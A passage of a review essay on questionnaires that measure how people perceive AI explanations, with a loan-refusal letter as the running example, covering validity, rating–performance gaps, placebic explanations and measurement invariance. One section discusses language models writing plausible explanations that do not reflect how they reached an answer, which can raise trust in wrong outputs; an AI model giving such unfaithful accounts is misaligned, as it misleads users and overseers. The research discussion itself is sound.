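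Anyone who wants to use SIPA in English should check the wording first. Schrills and colleagues also wrote a plain-language version, and their paper prints identical English items for both. One of the two lists must be wrong, because the Spotify users completed both versions in one sitting and their scores correlated at only 0.52, which is very low for the same six statements. The error is probably in the standard list, since the researchers describe items beginning with "I" as typical of the plain version, and all six printed items begin that way.

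SIPA and the predictability scale overlap so heavily that a bank would learn little from using both. In the restaurant study, they correlated at 0.856, or 0.99 after correction for unreliability. Schuff and colleagues consider them distinct because 0.856 is lower than the average correlation among their own subscores, but that average came from the first study, in which the scores were more reliable. Predictability did correlate more strongly with trust (0.56) than SIPA did (0.42), which is some evidence of a difference.

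### Transparency, perceived and wanted

An applicant may not want to know everything about the bank's system, so a low transparency score is not always a fault. Hein and colleagues therefore built the TechTra Scales, two matching scales that measure how transparent a technology seems and how transparent people want it to be. The ten items in the first scale begin "It seems transparent to me", and those in the second begin "It should be transparent to me". Both use the same endings, such as "how the technological product works" and "what personal data the technological product uses".

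In the first of three studies, 191 people rated their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. They found the chatbot the least transparent and wanted transparency from it the most. In the second, 23 user experience professionals found the scales easy to use. In the third, 73 people talked to a robot, controlled by a hidden operator, that guessed their age and identified a flower. When the robot explained how it had done this, perceived transparency was 4.69 out of 7, compared with 3.96 without an explanation. The need for transparency was about the same in both groups, as expected, and averaged 5.87.

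The two scores were nearly uncorrelated in every study (−0.09, 0.14 and 0.13), which makes the gap between them unusually reliable. Given the reliabilities and spreads from the robot study, the gap has a reliability of about 0.86, compared with 0.50 for the gap between clarity and completeness in the earlier loan example. Gaps on single facets are less certain, because each facet has only one or two items.

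A principal component analysis by Hein and colleagues suggested one component per scale, but this method doesn't separate the items' common variance from error, and nobody has yet tested the structure with a confirmatory factor analysis. The ten items also resemble a checklist of things to know, so it is risky to drop any of them because of item statistics. Hein and colleagues removed two items about errors, partly because they loaded weakly and partly because people who had met no error might be unable to answer. Those two had the highest average need of the 21 candidate items. They would matter to a refused applicant who suspects a mistake in the bank's records.

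The scales suit a designer who asks about needs before building a product, asks about perceptions afterwards, and works on the largest gaps between the two. Hein and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean a product is better.

For systems that recommend films, products or hotels, Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2022), in *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users' Perception of Transparency*, divide transparency into four factors with 13 items in total:

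- *input*, or what data the system uses (3 items)
- *functionality*, or how it arrives at recommendations (5 items)
- *output*, or why an item suits the user (3 items)
- *interaction*, or what the user can do to get better recommendations (2 items).

The researchers asked 171 people to browse Amazon, Spotify, Netflix, Tripadvisor or Booking with their own accounts and then answer 34 draft items. The four-factor model fit well (CFI = 0.975, RMSEA = 0.050), but the researchers tested it on the same answers they used to select the items. The factors correlated at 0.35 to 0.49, or about 0.41 to 0.58 after correction for unreliability. These four scores therefore contain different information, unlike the subscores for predictability.

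The difference between the functionality and output factors is less certain. Four of the five functionality items begin "The system provided information", and two of these match output items in content. For example, "The system provided information to understand why the items were recommended" belongs to functionality, but "I understood why the items were recommended to me" belongs to output. The factors may partly separate receiving information from understanding it, and Hellmann and colleagues offer a similar interpretation. That distinction is useful, but it makes "functionality" a misleading name. The functionality items may also have grouped together because they share wording.

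People who felt they understood the output were more willing to follow recommendations, while those who felt they knew what data the recommender used were slightly less willing. Hellmann and colleagues call their questionnaire a first version, and they did not vary the systems experimentally, so the questionnaire is best for finding which part of a recommender seems opaque to its users.

### The refused applicant's answers

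| Questionnaire | Perception | Items | Participants | Structure | Main evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Understandability | Understanding of one input and its relevance | 8 or 9 | 1,440 | Two factors | Structure held in new people's answers |
| Perceived System Predictability | Ability to predict the system | 6 | 200 and 200 | One factor | Scores varied with the system's predictability |
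| SIPA | Awareness of how the system processes information | 6 | 317 and 230 | Three facets, untested | Scores differed between two robot displays |
| TechTra | Information people feel they have, and want | 10 and 10 | 191, 23 and 73 | One component each | Perceived transparency was higher with an explanation |
| Recommender transparency | Clarity of input, workings, output and possible actions | 13 | 171 | Four factors | Factors distinct from one another |

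Suppose the bank's letter attributes the refusal to high debt and a low credit score. On the feature scale, the applicant would report whether they know what "debt" and "credit score" measure and think these matter for a loan. On SIPA, they would report whether they know what information the system had, how it led to the refusal, and what changing it would do. On the TechTra Scales, they would report what they wanted to know and how much of it seems clear. On the predictability scale, they would report whether they could tell what the system would decide next time. On an adapted version of the recommender questionnaire, they would report whether they know what to change to get a better result.

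One person could reasonably give very different answers. The applicant may know exactly what debt is and that paying some off would help, and so give high scores for the feature and for interaction. But they may have no idea how the system weighs debt against credit score, or whether paying off half would be enough, and so give low scores on SIPA and predictability.

Two of the questionnaires fit the case badly. The item "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves" makes little sense to someone who has seen one decision, though the bank's loan officers, who see hundreds, could answer it. The recommender items measure how well results match the user's preferences, which doesn't suit loan decisions because every applicant prefers approval. The bank could reword the recommender items, but it would then have to test the new wording.

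### The cost of narrow scores

Using all five questionnaires would be a burden. If the letter named five numerical inputs, they would require 85 answers, 40 of them for the feature scale. Rossberg and colleagues avoided this by having each person rate only some of the features, which works for comparing features but not for describing one person's understanding of a whole letter.

Inconsistent names also make results hard to combine. In SIPA, "transparency" is mainly about what information the system has. In TechTra it covers everything from personal data to how far one can trust the product, and in the recommender questionnaire it has four parts. What data the system uses counts as "transparency" in SIPA, "data" in TechTra, and "input" in the recommender questionnaire. A reviewer who grouped studies by construct name would mix different perceptions and separate similar ones, so it is safer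 to group them by reading the items.

The scores cannot simply be combined into an overall rating, because they use answer scales of five, six or seven points, and nobody has established how much a gain in predictability is worth compared with a gain in understanding. Testing every score separately makes false positives more likely. If two letters were really equal, five independent tests at the .05 level would have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant difference. A bank that wants to compare letters should therefore pick one main score in advance, based on the decision it has to make. For example, if it wants applicants to know how to improve their chances, it needs questions about possible actions rather than a score for how well they know the system's data.

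If the goal is only to choose between two letters, the forced choice used in the feature study may be the better tool. Asking people which explanation they understood better revealed a difference that a ten-item scale missed. But a forced choice doesn't show why people preferred one explanation or whether either was good enough. A narrow questionnaire can help explain the preference.

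## Do high ratings show that an explanation works?

People's scores on the predictability scale barely correlated with how well they predicted the system. A study that collects only ratings would miss this mismatch. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts from XAI methods with and without a language model's explanation. The explanation raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. Both are perceptions, so the result doesn't show whether anyone read the charts more accurately.

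### Perceived and observed understanding

Stumpf and colleagues recommend comparing perceived understanding with *observed understanding*, which is measured with a test. The test can cover what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do in another case. For example, a refused loan applicant might have to say which inputs counted, why they led to a refusal, and whether paying off half the debt would change the result.

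Comparing applicants' ratings with their test scores is useful because different mismatches predict different mistakes. An applicant who feels well informed but fails the test may pay off the wrong debt and apply again, so they need a letter that corrects the false belief. One who passes the test but feels lost may never reapply, despite knowing what to do, and needs a letter that states more plainly what they have already worked out.

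An average can hide this gap because overconfident and underconfident people cancel out. Asking people how sure they are of each answer is better, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They asked 100 people which of four goals, such as eating dots or staying alive, an AI agent was pursuing in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each.

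People who watched video clips of the agent in similar situations were right in 31% of the answers they called "unconfident" and 60% of those they called "very confident". For people who read a description of the agent's next move, the figures were 29% and 21%, and guessing would give 25%. Confidence was therefore a rough guide to accuracy only for the people who watched the clips.

Ratings also depend on when people are asked. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues, 2025), 271 people studied how a program picks a restaurant for a group of friends. They rated their understanding before and after a six-question test. The second ratings were lower, presumably because people noticed during the test what they didn't know. Neither text nor charts explaining the program's choice significantly improved the test results or the final ratings, compared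 with no explanation.

### Explanations with no content

A *placebic* explanation has the form of a reason but gives no new information. The term comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people accepted an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. An *actionable* explanation gives the reader something to use next time. If a questionnaire measures whether explanations work, it should distinguish between the two.

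In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this with a chess-teaching assistant. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles, then tried up to five more without help. After a wrong move in practice, the assistant showed everyone the best move. One group got no reason, another got a placebic reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got an actionable reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

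The test score was higher for people who solved puzzles faster and in fewer moves. The actionable group averaged 0.129, equivalent to solving a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds. The placebic group averaged 0.102, equivalent to two moves and 48 seconds, and the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.024). The group without reasons averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from either. The analysis covered 208 attempts by 70 people. The researchers had removed another 163 attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. Removing such attempts could bias a test of performance, but each group lost about the same share.

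The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the assistant, or how much they thought its explanations helped. But with only about 30 raters per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

Shymanski and colleagues had also expected any explanation, however poor, to satisfy people more than no explanation. The data did not support this, and the group that got no explanations may even have been the most satisfied. The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

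Their larger study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), split 189 participants equally into three groups. Participants chose the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments.

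In the test, the actionable group was off by 2.52 years on average, the placebic group by 3.05, and the group without explanations by 2.87. The table compares the actionable and placebic groups.

| Measure | Did it separate the two? | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | Yes (p = 0.003) | |
| Bonus earned for accuracy | Yes (p = 0.008) | |
| Satisfaction with the assistant | No, equal to within half a point | −0.07 |
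| Perceived explanatory power | Unclear (p = 0.09) | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with the practice | Unclear (p = 0.45) | −0.39 |

The equivalence result is the most striking, but two of the three items behind it measure whether people enjoyed the assistant, which shouldn't be expected to show whether an explanation had content. The items on explanatory power are more relevant, and they distinguished the groups somewhat better. By the reported statistics, the actionable group scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on them, half the size of the gap in test error. A study of this size would detect a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about 40% of the time. There is therefore strong evidence that satisfaction with the assistant doesn't show whether an explanation works, but much weaker evidence that more specific ratings don't.

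The correlations of −0.32 and −0.39 may also make the questionnaire look more valid than it is. Before filling in the survey, participants saw their error and bonus after every test question. Those who had done well knew it and may have credited the practice and the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflected participants' performance more than the type of explanation. As in the chess study, placebic explanations were no more satisfying than none, at least judging by participants' satisfaction with the practice.

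### Scoring the task and the experience separately

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of evidence from the start. They gave 240 people diagrams in which arrows show what causes what, for example how private tutoring affects exam results. With the diagram, half read a direct description of it and the other half read a story containing the same facts.

Six questions with correct answers fixed in advance tested whether participants could tell different causal structures apart. For instance, if tutoring affects exam results partly by changing how much pupils sleep, comparing only pupils who sleep equally long misses part of tutoring's total effect. Participants separately rated six aspects of the experience, including vividness, trust and mental effort.

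The story clearly improved only one rating, the feeling of being present in the situation, which rose from 5.22 to 5.77 out of 7. Average accuracy was 91.5% with the story and 87.9% with the direct text. The main analysis did not establish a difference in accuracy (odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 7.10), although a secondary analysis found a small advantage for the story. Combining accuracy and experience ratings into one score would have made the story look better at teaching than the test results supported.

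The story helped most with questions like the one about sleep, where it raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. A single total score would not have shown this. In the restaurant study, people likewise spotted wrong recommendations 82% to 91% of the time but correctly answered only about 53% of the questions on what would change a recommendation. Some of that difference comes from guessing, since spotting an error was a yes-or-no question.

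### How closely ratings follow performance

Baer and colleagues provide the most detailed correlations. Their 200 participants looked at curves with highlighted regions and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region that mattered. Five items adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but with correct predictions at no more than 0.24 overall. When the highlighting was fully correct, the correlations with correct predictions were 0.28 to 0.43. Even at 0.43, ratings and predictions share only 18% of their variance.

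Some people also felt that they understood the AI when their predictions were barely better than guessing. With the least accurate highlighting, 52.5% of predictions were right, yet 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct highlighting, 69% of predictions were right and 59% of people agreed.

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated their understanding of the video clips at 3.56 out of 5 and of the next-move descriptions at 3.50. They identified the goal 53.0% of the time with the clips and 28.7% with the descriptions. A developer who saw only the ratings would have considered the two about equally good.

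### The persuasion objection

These results suggest that ratings may reward explanations for being convincing. The argument has four premises.

1. Readers who cannot inspect the system judge an explanation by how it reads.
2. An explanation can read well without being true to the system or useful.
3. Developers who choose explanations by their ratings will therefore tend to choose convincing ones.
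4. A convincing explanation of a wrong output makes people more likely to accept the error.

If all four hold, choosing explanations by their ratings could make an AI system more dangerous to its users.

The placebic studies support the idea that an explanation can please without being useful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether the explanations that language models write for their own answers are true to the system. These explanations are usually plausible, which can hide that the model reached its answer in another way. Technical terms may also impress a lay reader even when a doctor would notice that the reasoning is flawed.

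The best direct test is in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). In five groups of 25, people judged whether an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

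In 83% of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, a higher share than for any other format. But a different model wrote that argument after the answer had been given. The reasoning text came from the model that answered, yet participants said it helped in only 56.5% of cases. That text may not describe the model's actual computation either, but the ranking suggests that participants weren't rating how well each text reflected the AI's reasoning.

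The evidence that persuasion does harm is weaker. People who read the one-sided argument accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for those who saw only the answer. With about 100 such judgements per group, the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance. Acceptance of *right* answers rose far more, from 60.4% to 74.0%. The one-sided argument seems to have helped people recognise right answers without helping them reject wrong ones. The figures fit this claim better than Palod and colleagues' stronger conclusion that such explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

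Showing arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 46.9%, although people called this format helpful less often (72.4%). If that drop is real, selecting a format by its ratings would have been a mistake. But an 11-point gap between groups of this size could be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues also found that people who called the reasoning text helpful judged the answer correctly less often than those who did not (55.8% versus 66.7%). The pattern was reversed with both kinds of argument, so persuasion may not explain this result. People also rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a text helpful because they had decided to believe it.

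### Why readers cannot judge fidelity

The premise that readers can only judge how an explanation reads is the most secure of the four. To check fidelity, someone has to change the factor the explanation names and see whether the output changes. If a letter gives low income as the reason for a rejection, the bank can rerun the system with a higher income and everything else unchanged. The applicant can't do this, because earning more takes months, and by then their debts and perhaps the bank's system will have changed too.

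Even people who have seen many of a system's decisions may not notice that its explanations are wrong. Suppose a loan officer has read a thousand refusals that all list low income as the reason, but the system relies on postcode. People in poorer areas tend to earn less, so most of the refusals would look just as they would if income were the cause. Only cases where income and postcode would lead to different decisions would reveal the error, and the officer would have to look for them.

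Asking experts to rate explanations doesn't solve the problem either. A credit expert can tell whether low income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but not whether it led this system to refuse one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested language models' explanations against their behaviour by having other models use each explanation to predict what the first model would do. For leading models, about 7% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong prediction. Finding these cases required a record of the model's behaviour, which someone who only reads the explanation doesn't have.

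### Satisfaction as a goal

One reply to the objection is that satisfaction matters whether or not it predicts anything else. For example, a refusal letter is part of how a bank treats people. If two letters are equally accurate and useful, the one that leaves applicants less confused is better, and only the applicants can report which one that is. For this purpose, questionnaire scores don't need to correlate with performance.

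But this is a reason to value satisfaction only as one outcome among several. An applicant who was content with a letter would probably stop being content if they learned that it gave a false reason. So the value of satisfaction depends partly on whether the letter is true, which the rating doesn't measure. A developer who defends ratings this way also can't use a high score as evidence that people understand the system.

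### Unreliable tests

Another reply is that the tests may be at fault. Random error in either measure weakens a correlation, an effect called *attenuation*:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

The Ms. Pac-Man study shows how large the effect can be. The reliability of a test marked right or wrong can be estimated from the number of questions $k$, the mean score $M$ and the variance $\sigma^2$, if the questions are about equally hard (the Kuder–Richardson formula 21). From the counts in Towers and colleagues, the four questions on the video clips had a mean of 2.13 and a variance of 1.35, so

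$$\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{M(k-M)}{k\sigma^2}\right)=\frac{4}{3}\left(1-\frac{2.13\times1.87}{4\times1.35}\right)\approx0.35$$

Suppose the rating of understanding has a reliability of 0.70 and its true correlation with performance is 0.60. Since the test's reliability is 0.35, the observed correlation would be $0.60 \times \sqrt{0.35 \times 0.70}$, or about 0.30. Even a true correlation of 1 would produce an observed correlation of only 0.49. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that four questions provide little data and suggest ten or twelve, which would raise the test's reliability to about 0.6, but it would take about 30 questions to reach 0.80.

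Very easy tests have a similar problem. In the study by Deng and colleagues, 77% of participants answered all six questions correctly, so the test could not distinguish among them, and no rating could have correlated strongly with participants' scores.

Very hard tests fail too, because differences in scores are then mostly due to luck. The same formula gives rough estimates of reliability for the 20 predictions in the study by Baer and colleagues.

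| Correctness of the highlighting | Correct predictions | Estimated reliability of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 0.85 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 0.29 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 0.21 |

The near-zero correlations in the last two rows are therefore weak evidence against ratings. At 85%, attenuation explains much less, because it would reduce correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 only to about 0.25 to 0.38, and most of the observed correlations were close to zero. Chance may explain part of the remaining gap, since that group had only 51 people.

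A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that correctly predicting what a system will do doesn't show that someone understood the explanation. Of the 23 people who made at least 16 correct predictions with fully correct highlighting, only 12 could describe the pattern that the AI used. The others may have learned a trick that worked, or understood the pattern but couldn't put it into words.

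Attenuation also affects only correlations, since random errors largely cancel out in group averages. An unreliable test therefore can't explain why the clips and the next-move descriptions got similar ratings when people did nearly twice as well with the clips. It also can't explain why people liked the Social Security assistant equally with and without real reasons. If a bank gave each of two letters to a few hundred applicants, even a four-question test could show which letter taught them more, though not which applicants had understood their letter.

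## Can scores be compared across studies and groups of people?

A bank that has compared two of its own letters may also want to know whether the better one scores higher than the explanations in published studies, or whether its loan officers like it as much as its applicants do. These comparisons are valid only if everyone answers the same questions and the questions work the same way for everyone. XAI studies seldom meet the first condition, and researchers seem never to have tested the second.

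### How many studies share a questionnaire

In *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, Kim, Maathuis and Sent examined 73 papers that compared explanations in user studies. Only 19 of them (26%) used a questionnaire or other framework that appeared in at least one other paper in the sample. In the other 54 papers, researchers wrote their own measures or adapted one that appeared only once.

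Even 26% is too high for ratings of explanations, because eight of the nine shared frameworks measure something else, such as trust, mental workload or usability. The exception is Hoffman's Explanation Satisfaction Scale. However, the count misses any paper that faithfully used an established questionnaire but was the only one in the sample to use it.

The review covers papers up to November 2023, and newer reviews show no clear improvement. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), most studies created their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) finds a lack of standardisation and calls for validated questionnaires. *UX Remix* (2025), a paper on how researchers write questionnaire items, reports that about 71% of the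 questionnaires it counted appeared only once and that 55% of papers had modified their items. None of these papers repeats the 2024 count, so it is unclear whether the 26% has changed.

Researchers often have good reasons to change a questionnaire. For example, Hoffman's scale includes an item about whether the explanation "tells me how to use" the system, which makes little sense to someone whose application was refused. Hein and colleagues note that mixing and modifying existing items is efficient, but that researchers rarely evaluate the resulting questionnaire thoroughly.

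### What small changes do to a score

Of the four papers that used Hoffman's scale, one kept only five items and gave them seven answer options, and another did not report which items it used. The other two used eight items with five options, which matches the length and format of Hoffman's scale for users. Kim and colleagues count these two as altered as well, because they compare them with a form in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that has nine items and three options. Experts used that form to judge the draft items.

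Dropping items can change a score a lot. Suppose applicants give a letter an average of 4.2 on five of the eight items and 2.8 on the three about detail, completeness and accuracy. The average across all eight items is about 3.7, but a study that kept only the five higher-rated items would report 4.2 for the same letter.

Researchers who combine studies often convert results to Cohen's $d$, which removes the difference between five-point and seven-point answers. It doesn't remove the effect of a shorter scale, because random error increases the spread of scores:

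$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If an explanation truly raises satisfaction by half a standard deviation, a study using a scale with a reliability of 0.86 would find a $d$ of 0.46 on average. A study using a single item from that scale, with a reliability of about 0.43, would find 0.33. A reader might conclude that explanations helped less in the second study, although only the questionnaire was different.

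Changing the wording of a questionnaire item can also change what it measures. Kim and colleagues found that some studies measured a system's benevolence with the statement that it "would do its best to help me", and others with the statement that it "wants to understand my needs and preferences". An applicant using a chatbot that asks many questions might agree with the second statement but doubt the first.

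Added items cause similar problems. *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Siegel, Kraetzer and colleagues, 2024) proposed five more questions for the System Causability Scale, for experts who use AI to detect deepfakes. Two are about whether the expert could explain the decision to a colleague or to the person affected, which matters if the case goes to court. Another two are about whether the algorithm is published and whether the relevant community accepts it, which are facts about the algorithm that a better explanation would not change.

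Siegel and colleagues did not test the questions on anyone and left scoring to future work. If someone added all 15 answers and divided by 75, an expert who was neutral on the original ten items and gave the top answer to the five new ones would score 0.73, compared with 0.60 on the original scale. Researchers can avoid this discrepancy by leaving the original items intact and scoring any additions separately.

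### A scale under another name

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, asked 15 people to work with a simulated loan system. They received no explanation, a list of important features, a more detailed explanation, or one they could question. Sunny says the explainability items come from Nauta and colleagues' framework and cover correctness, completeness, coherence and usefulness in context.

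However, Nauta's framework is a list of properties, not a questionnaire. The seven items in Sunny's appendix are the first seven of Hoffman's 2018 scale, word for word except that "I know" replaces "I understand". The 2023 version in *Measures for explainable AI* has the same wording change and also has seven items, so it is probably the real source.

The wrong label matters because none of the seven items is about coherence, which in Nauta's list means agreement with what the user already believes. None is about correctness either, since the accuracy item is about the system, not the explanation. A reviewer who sorted studies by their stated framework would wrongly assume that this study had collected ratings of both properties.

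The scores are also hard to compare. Sunny gives the answer scale as 1 to 5 in the text and 1 to 7 in the appendix. The interactive explanation averaged 4.15, which is clear approval on a five-point scale but almost neutral on a seven-point one. The results table supports the five-point version. The table also gives an average of 2.81 for people who received no explanation, although the items ask them to rate "this explanation".

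### Measurement invariance

Identical wording is still not enough if groups use the questions differently. To test for *measurement invariance* between groups, researchers add an intercept $\tau_j$ to the latent variable model:

$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta + \varepsilon_j$$

If $\eta$ is satisfaction and zero is the average among applicants, the intercept is the typical answer to item $j$ from a person of average satisfaction. The test has three steps.

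1. **Same structure** (configural invariance). The same items belong to the same factors in each group. This fails if loan officers distinguish clarity from completeness and applicants don't.
2. **Same loadings** (metric invariance). A given rise in satisfaction raises each answer by the same amount in each group. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how strongly satisfaction goes with trust.
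3. **Same intercepts** (scalar invariance). Equally satisfied people give the same average answer to each item, whichever group they belong to. Only then can researchers compare the groups' average scores.

Researchers fit a confirmatory factor analysis to both groups at once. They force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check each time whether the fit becomes clearly worse. A common rule allows the comparative fit index (CFI) to fall by no more than 0.01 at each step.

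Suppose applicants and loan officers are equally satisfied with a letter and rate it on four items. The officers know that every scoring system makes mistakes and expect to see an error rate, so they rate the accuracy item 1.2 points lower than the applicants do. The last column shows what would happen if the officers used the items the same way applicants do but were less satisfied.

| Item | Applicants | Officers, equally satisfied | Officers, less satisfied |
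|---|---|---|---|
| I understand the decision | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| The letter is satisfying | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| The letter has enough detail | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| The letter shows how accurate the system is | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The two averages for the officers are the same, so the bank can't tell from the total whether the problem is with its letter or its questionnaire. Suppose satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1, every loading is 0.8, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 150 people per group, a t-test would then find a significant difference between equally satisfied groups about 80% of the time. Cronbach's alpha would be 0.80 in both groups, and the correlations between items would be identical, because intercepts don't affect either. Checking the reliability and factor structure in each group separately would miss the problem.

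A researcher who finds one deviant item can let its intercept differ between the groups, or compare them on the other three items. Both methods assume that most of the items work the same way in both groups. If the officers scored 1.2 points lower on two items and the same on the other two, they might be equally satisfied but unusually strict about the first pair, or less satisfied by 1.5 standard deviations but unusually generous about the second pair. Both explanations predict the same answers, so the researcher would have to interview officers about how they read the items to tell which is right.

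Studies with experts are usually far too small for such a test. Those in the review by Kim and colleagues had 24 participants on average and 124 at most, whereas a factor analysis needs a few hundred in each group.

### Untested groups and missing norms

None of the explanation questionnaires discussed so far seems to have a published invariance test across levels of expertise, domains or languages. Rossberg and colleagues had 1,440 people rate features from hiring, medicine and lending, so they could use their existing data to test whether their items work the same way in all three. Wijekoon and colleagues have ratings from students and from potential welfare claimants, but the two groups rated different applications, so if the test failed, it would be unclear whether the people or the applications were responsible.

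A translation can shift intercepts too. Attanasio and Mortezapour had their Italian version of the System Causability Scale translated back into English, and the scale's main developer checked the result. They reworded three items after the expert vote, so this check doesn't cover their final wording. The English item asks whether users could change the level of detail "on demand". The final Italian item asks whether they could adapt it to the requests they had received, which sounds more like serving someone else's needs.

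The Italian version also has nine items and divides the total by 45. *APOLLO* (2024), which tested warnings about phishing emails, used all ten items and divided by 50. Both methods give scores from 0.2 to 1, but the same answers can produce different scores. Someone who answers 4 to nine items and 2 to the item that the Italian version omits would score 0.76 on the full scale and 0.80 on the shorter one.

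The questionnaires also seem to lack *norms*, the published distribution of scores in a defined reference group. The System Usability Scale has an average of about 68, so a designer can judge whether 75 is good. A bank whose letter scores 3.7 out of 5 has no such average to compare it with. The midpoint of the answer scale is a poor substitute, since even the deliberately bad explanations in the XEQ pilot scored above it, with an average of 3.2. To establish norms, researchers would need to collect ratings of many explanations using the same questionnaire wording, which becomes harder with every new version of a scale.

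Until norms exist, studies could include a shared reference explanation. If loan officers rate both the bank's letter and a standard letter, and their strictness about accuracy lowers both scores by 0.3, the difference between the scores is unchanged. Researchers could then compare how much each new explanation improved on the reference. This works only if the loadings are equal and the scores are not close to the top or bottom of the scale.

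### The COSMIN criteria

Medical researchers have a standard method, COSMIN (COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments), for judging whether a questionnaire is ready for use. It lists the properties a questionnaire should have and the evidence required for each. Reviewers answer a set of questions about how well each study tested a property, and the lowest rating on any of them becomes the study's rating for that property. They then decide whether the results are good enough, so a scale can fail because it performed badly or remain undecided because nobody tested it properly.

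*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) applied these criteria to 16 tests and questionnaires on how well people understand and use AI. They are a useful comparison because both fields are young and rely mostly on self-reports.

| COSMIN property | What it requires | AI literacy scales with positive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Experts and intended users both judge the items | 8 of 16 |
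| Structural validity | Factor analysis or a similar method | 15 of 16, with mixed results for the other |
| Reliability | The same people answer more than once | 2 of 16 |
| Measurement invariance | The items work the same way in different subgroups | 2 of 16, both for gender only |
| Cross-cultural validity | A translation works like the original | None |
| Measurement error | The smallest change that exceeds random fluctuation | None |

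Three of the scales had been revalidated in another language, but Lintner found no test of cross-cultural validity. The revalidation studies showed that the translated scales had a sensible structure, but not that equally literate people would get the same score in both languages. In the loan example, too, the structure was the same in both groups, but the averages were not comparable.

Explanation questionnaires have much the same gaps, and often weaker evidence about their structure. A few, including the feature and predictability scales, do meet the requirement to consult both experts and users. Among the general questionnaires, only the XEQ Scale has been given to the same people twice. The results imply that one person's total, which can range from 18 to 90, would have to change by about 22 points before the bank could rule out random fluctuation with 95% confidence.

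That figure matters if the bank wants to follow one loan officer before and after training. Invariance is more important for comparing groups, because random errors average out as more people answer, but the bias from a shifted intercept remains. With 10,000 officers instead of 150, the average in the example would still be 0.3 points too low, and the bank would be more certain of the wrong conclusion because the random error would be smaller.

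## Can a language model answer the questionnaire in place of a person?

Researchers need many ratings to establish norms or test invariance, and people provide them slowly. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations for eight qualities. Each person took 42 minutes on average, or about 144 hours in total. Domnich and colleagues cite a survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods, in which only 21 involved users and about 7 used them to compare methods. Software can generate thousands of explanations in 144 hours. If a language model could also fill in the questionnaire, a bank could have scores for a hundred draft letters the same day.

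### XAI-Arena

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to produce 138,016 ratings of explanations. They also paid some people £6.50 each for 48 ratings. At that price, getting all 138,016 ratings from people would have cost nearly £19,000.

The explanations came from five XAI methods: SHAP; LIME; DiCE, which generates counterfactuals; partial dependence plots, which show how predictions change with one input; and permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values and measures how much accuracy drops. Most of the data was synthetic, but some came from real records of tumours, phone-company customers and house prices.

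Each prompt assigned GPT-5.4 one of four roles (machine learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user), described the system, and named the XAI method. GPT-5.4 then rated the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions. The table shows the results for explanations without charts.

| Dimension | Question, in summary | Average | Highest-rated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How clearly is it presented? | 5.70 | DiCE |
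| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive is it? | 5.03 | Permutation importance |
| Interpretability | How understandable is it overall? | 4.82 | Permutation importance |
| Faithfulness | How closely does it reflect the system's real reasoning? | 4.23 | SHAP |
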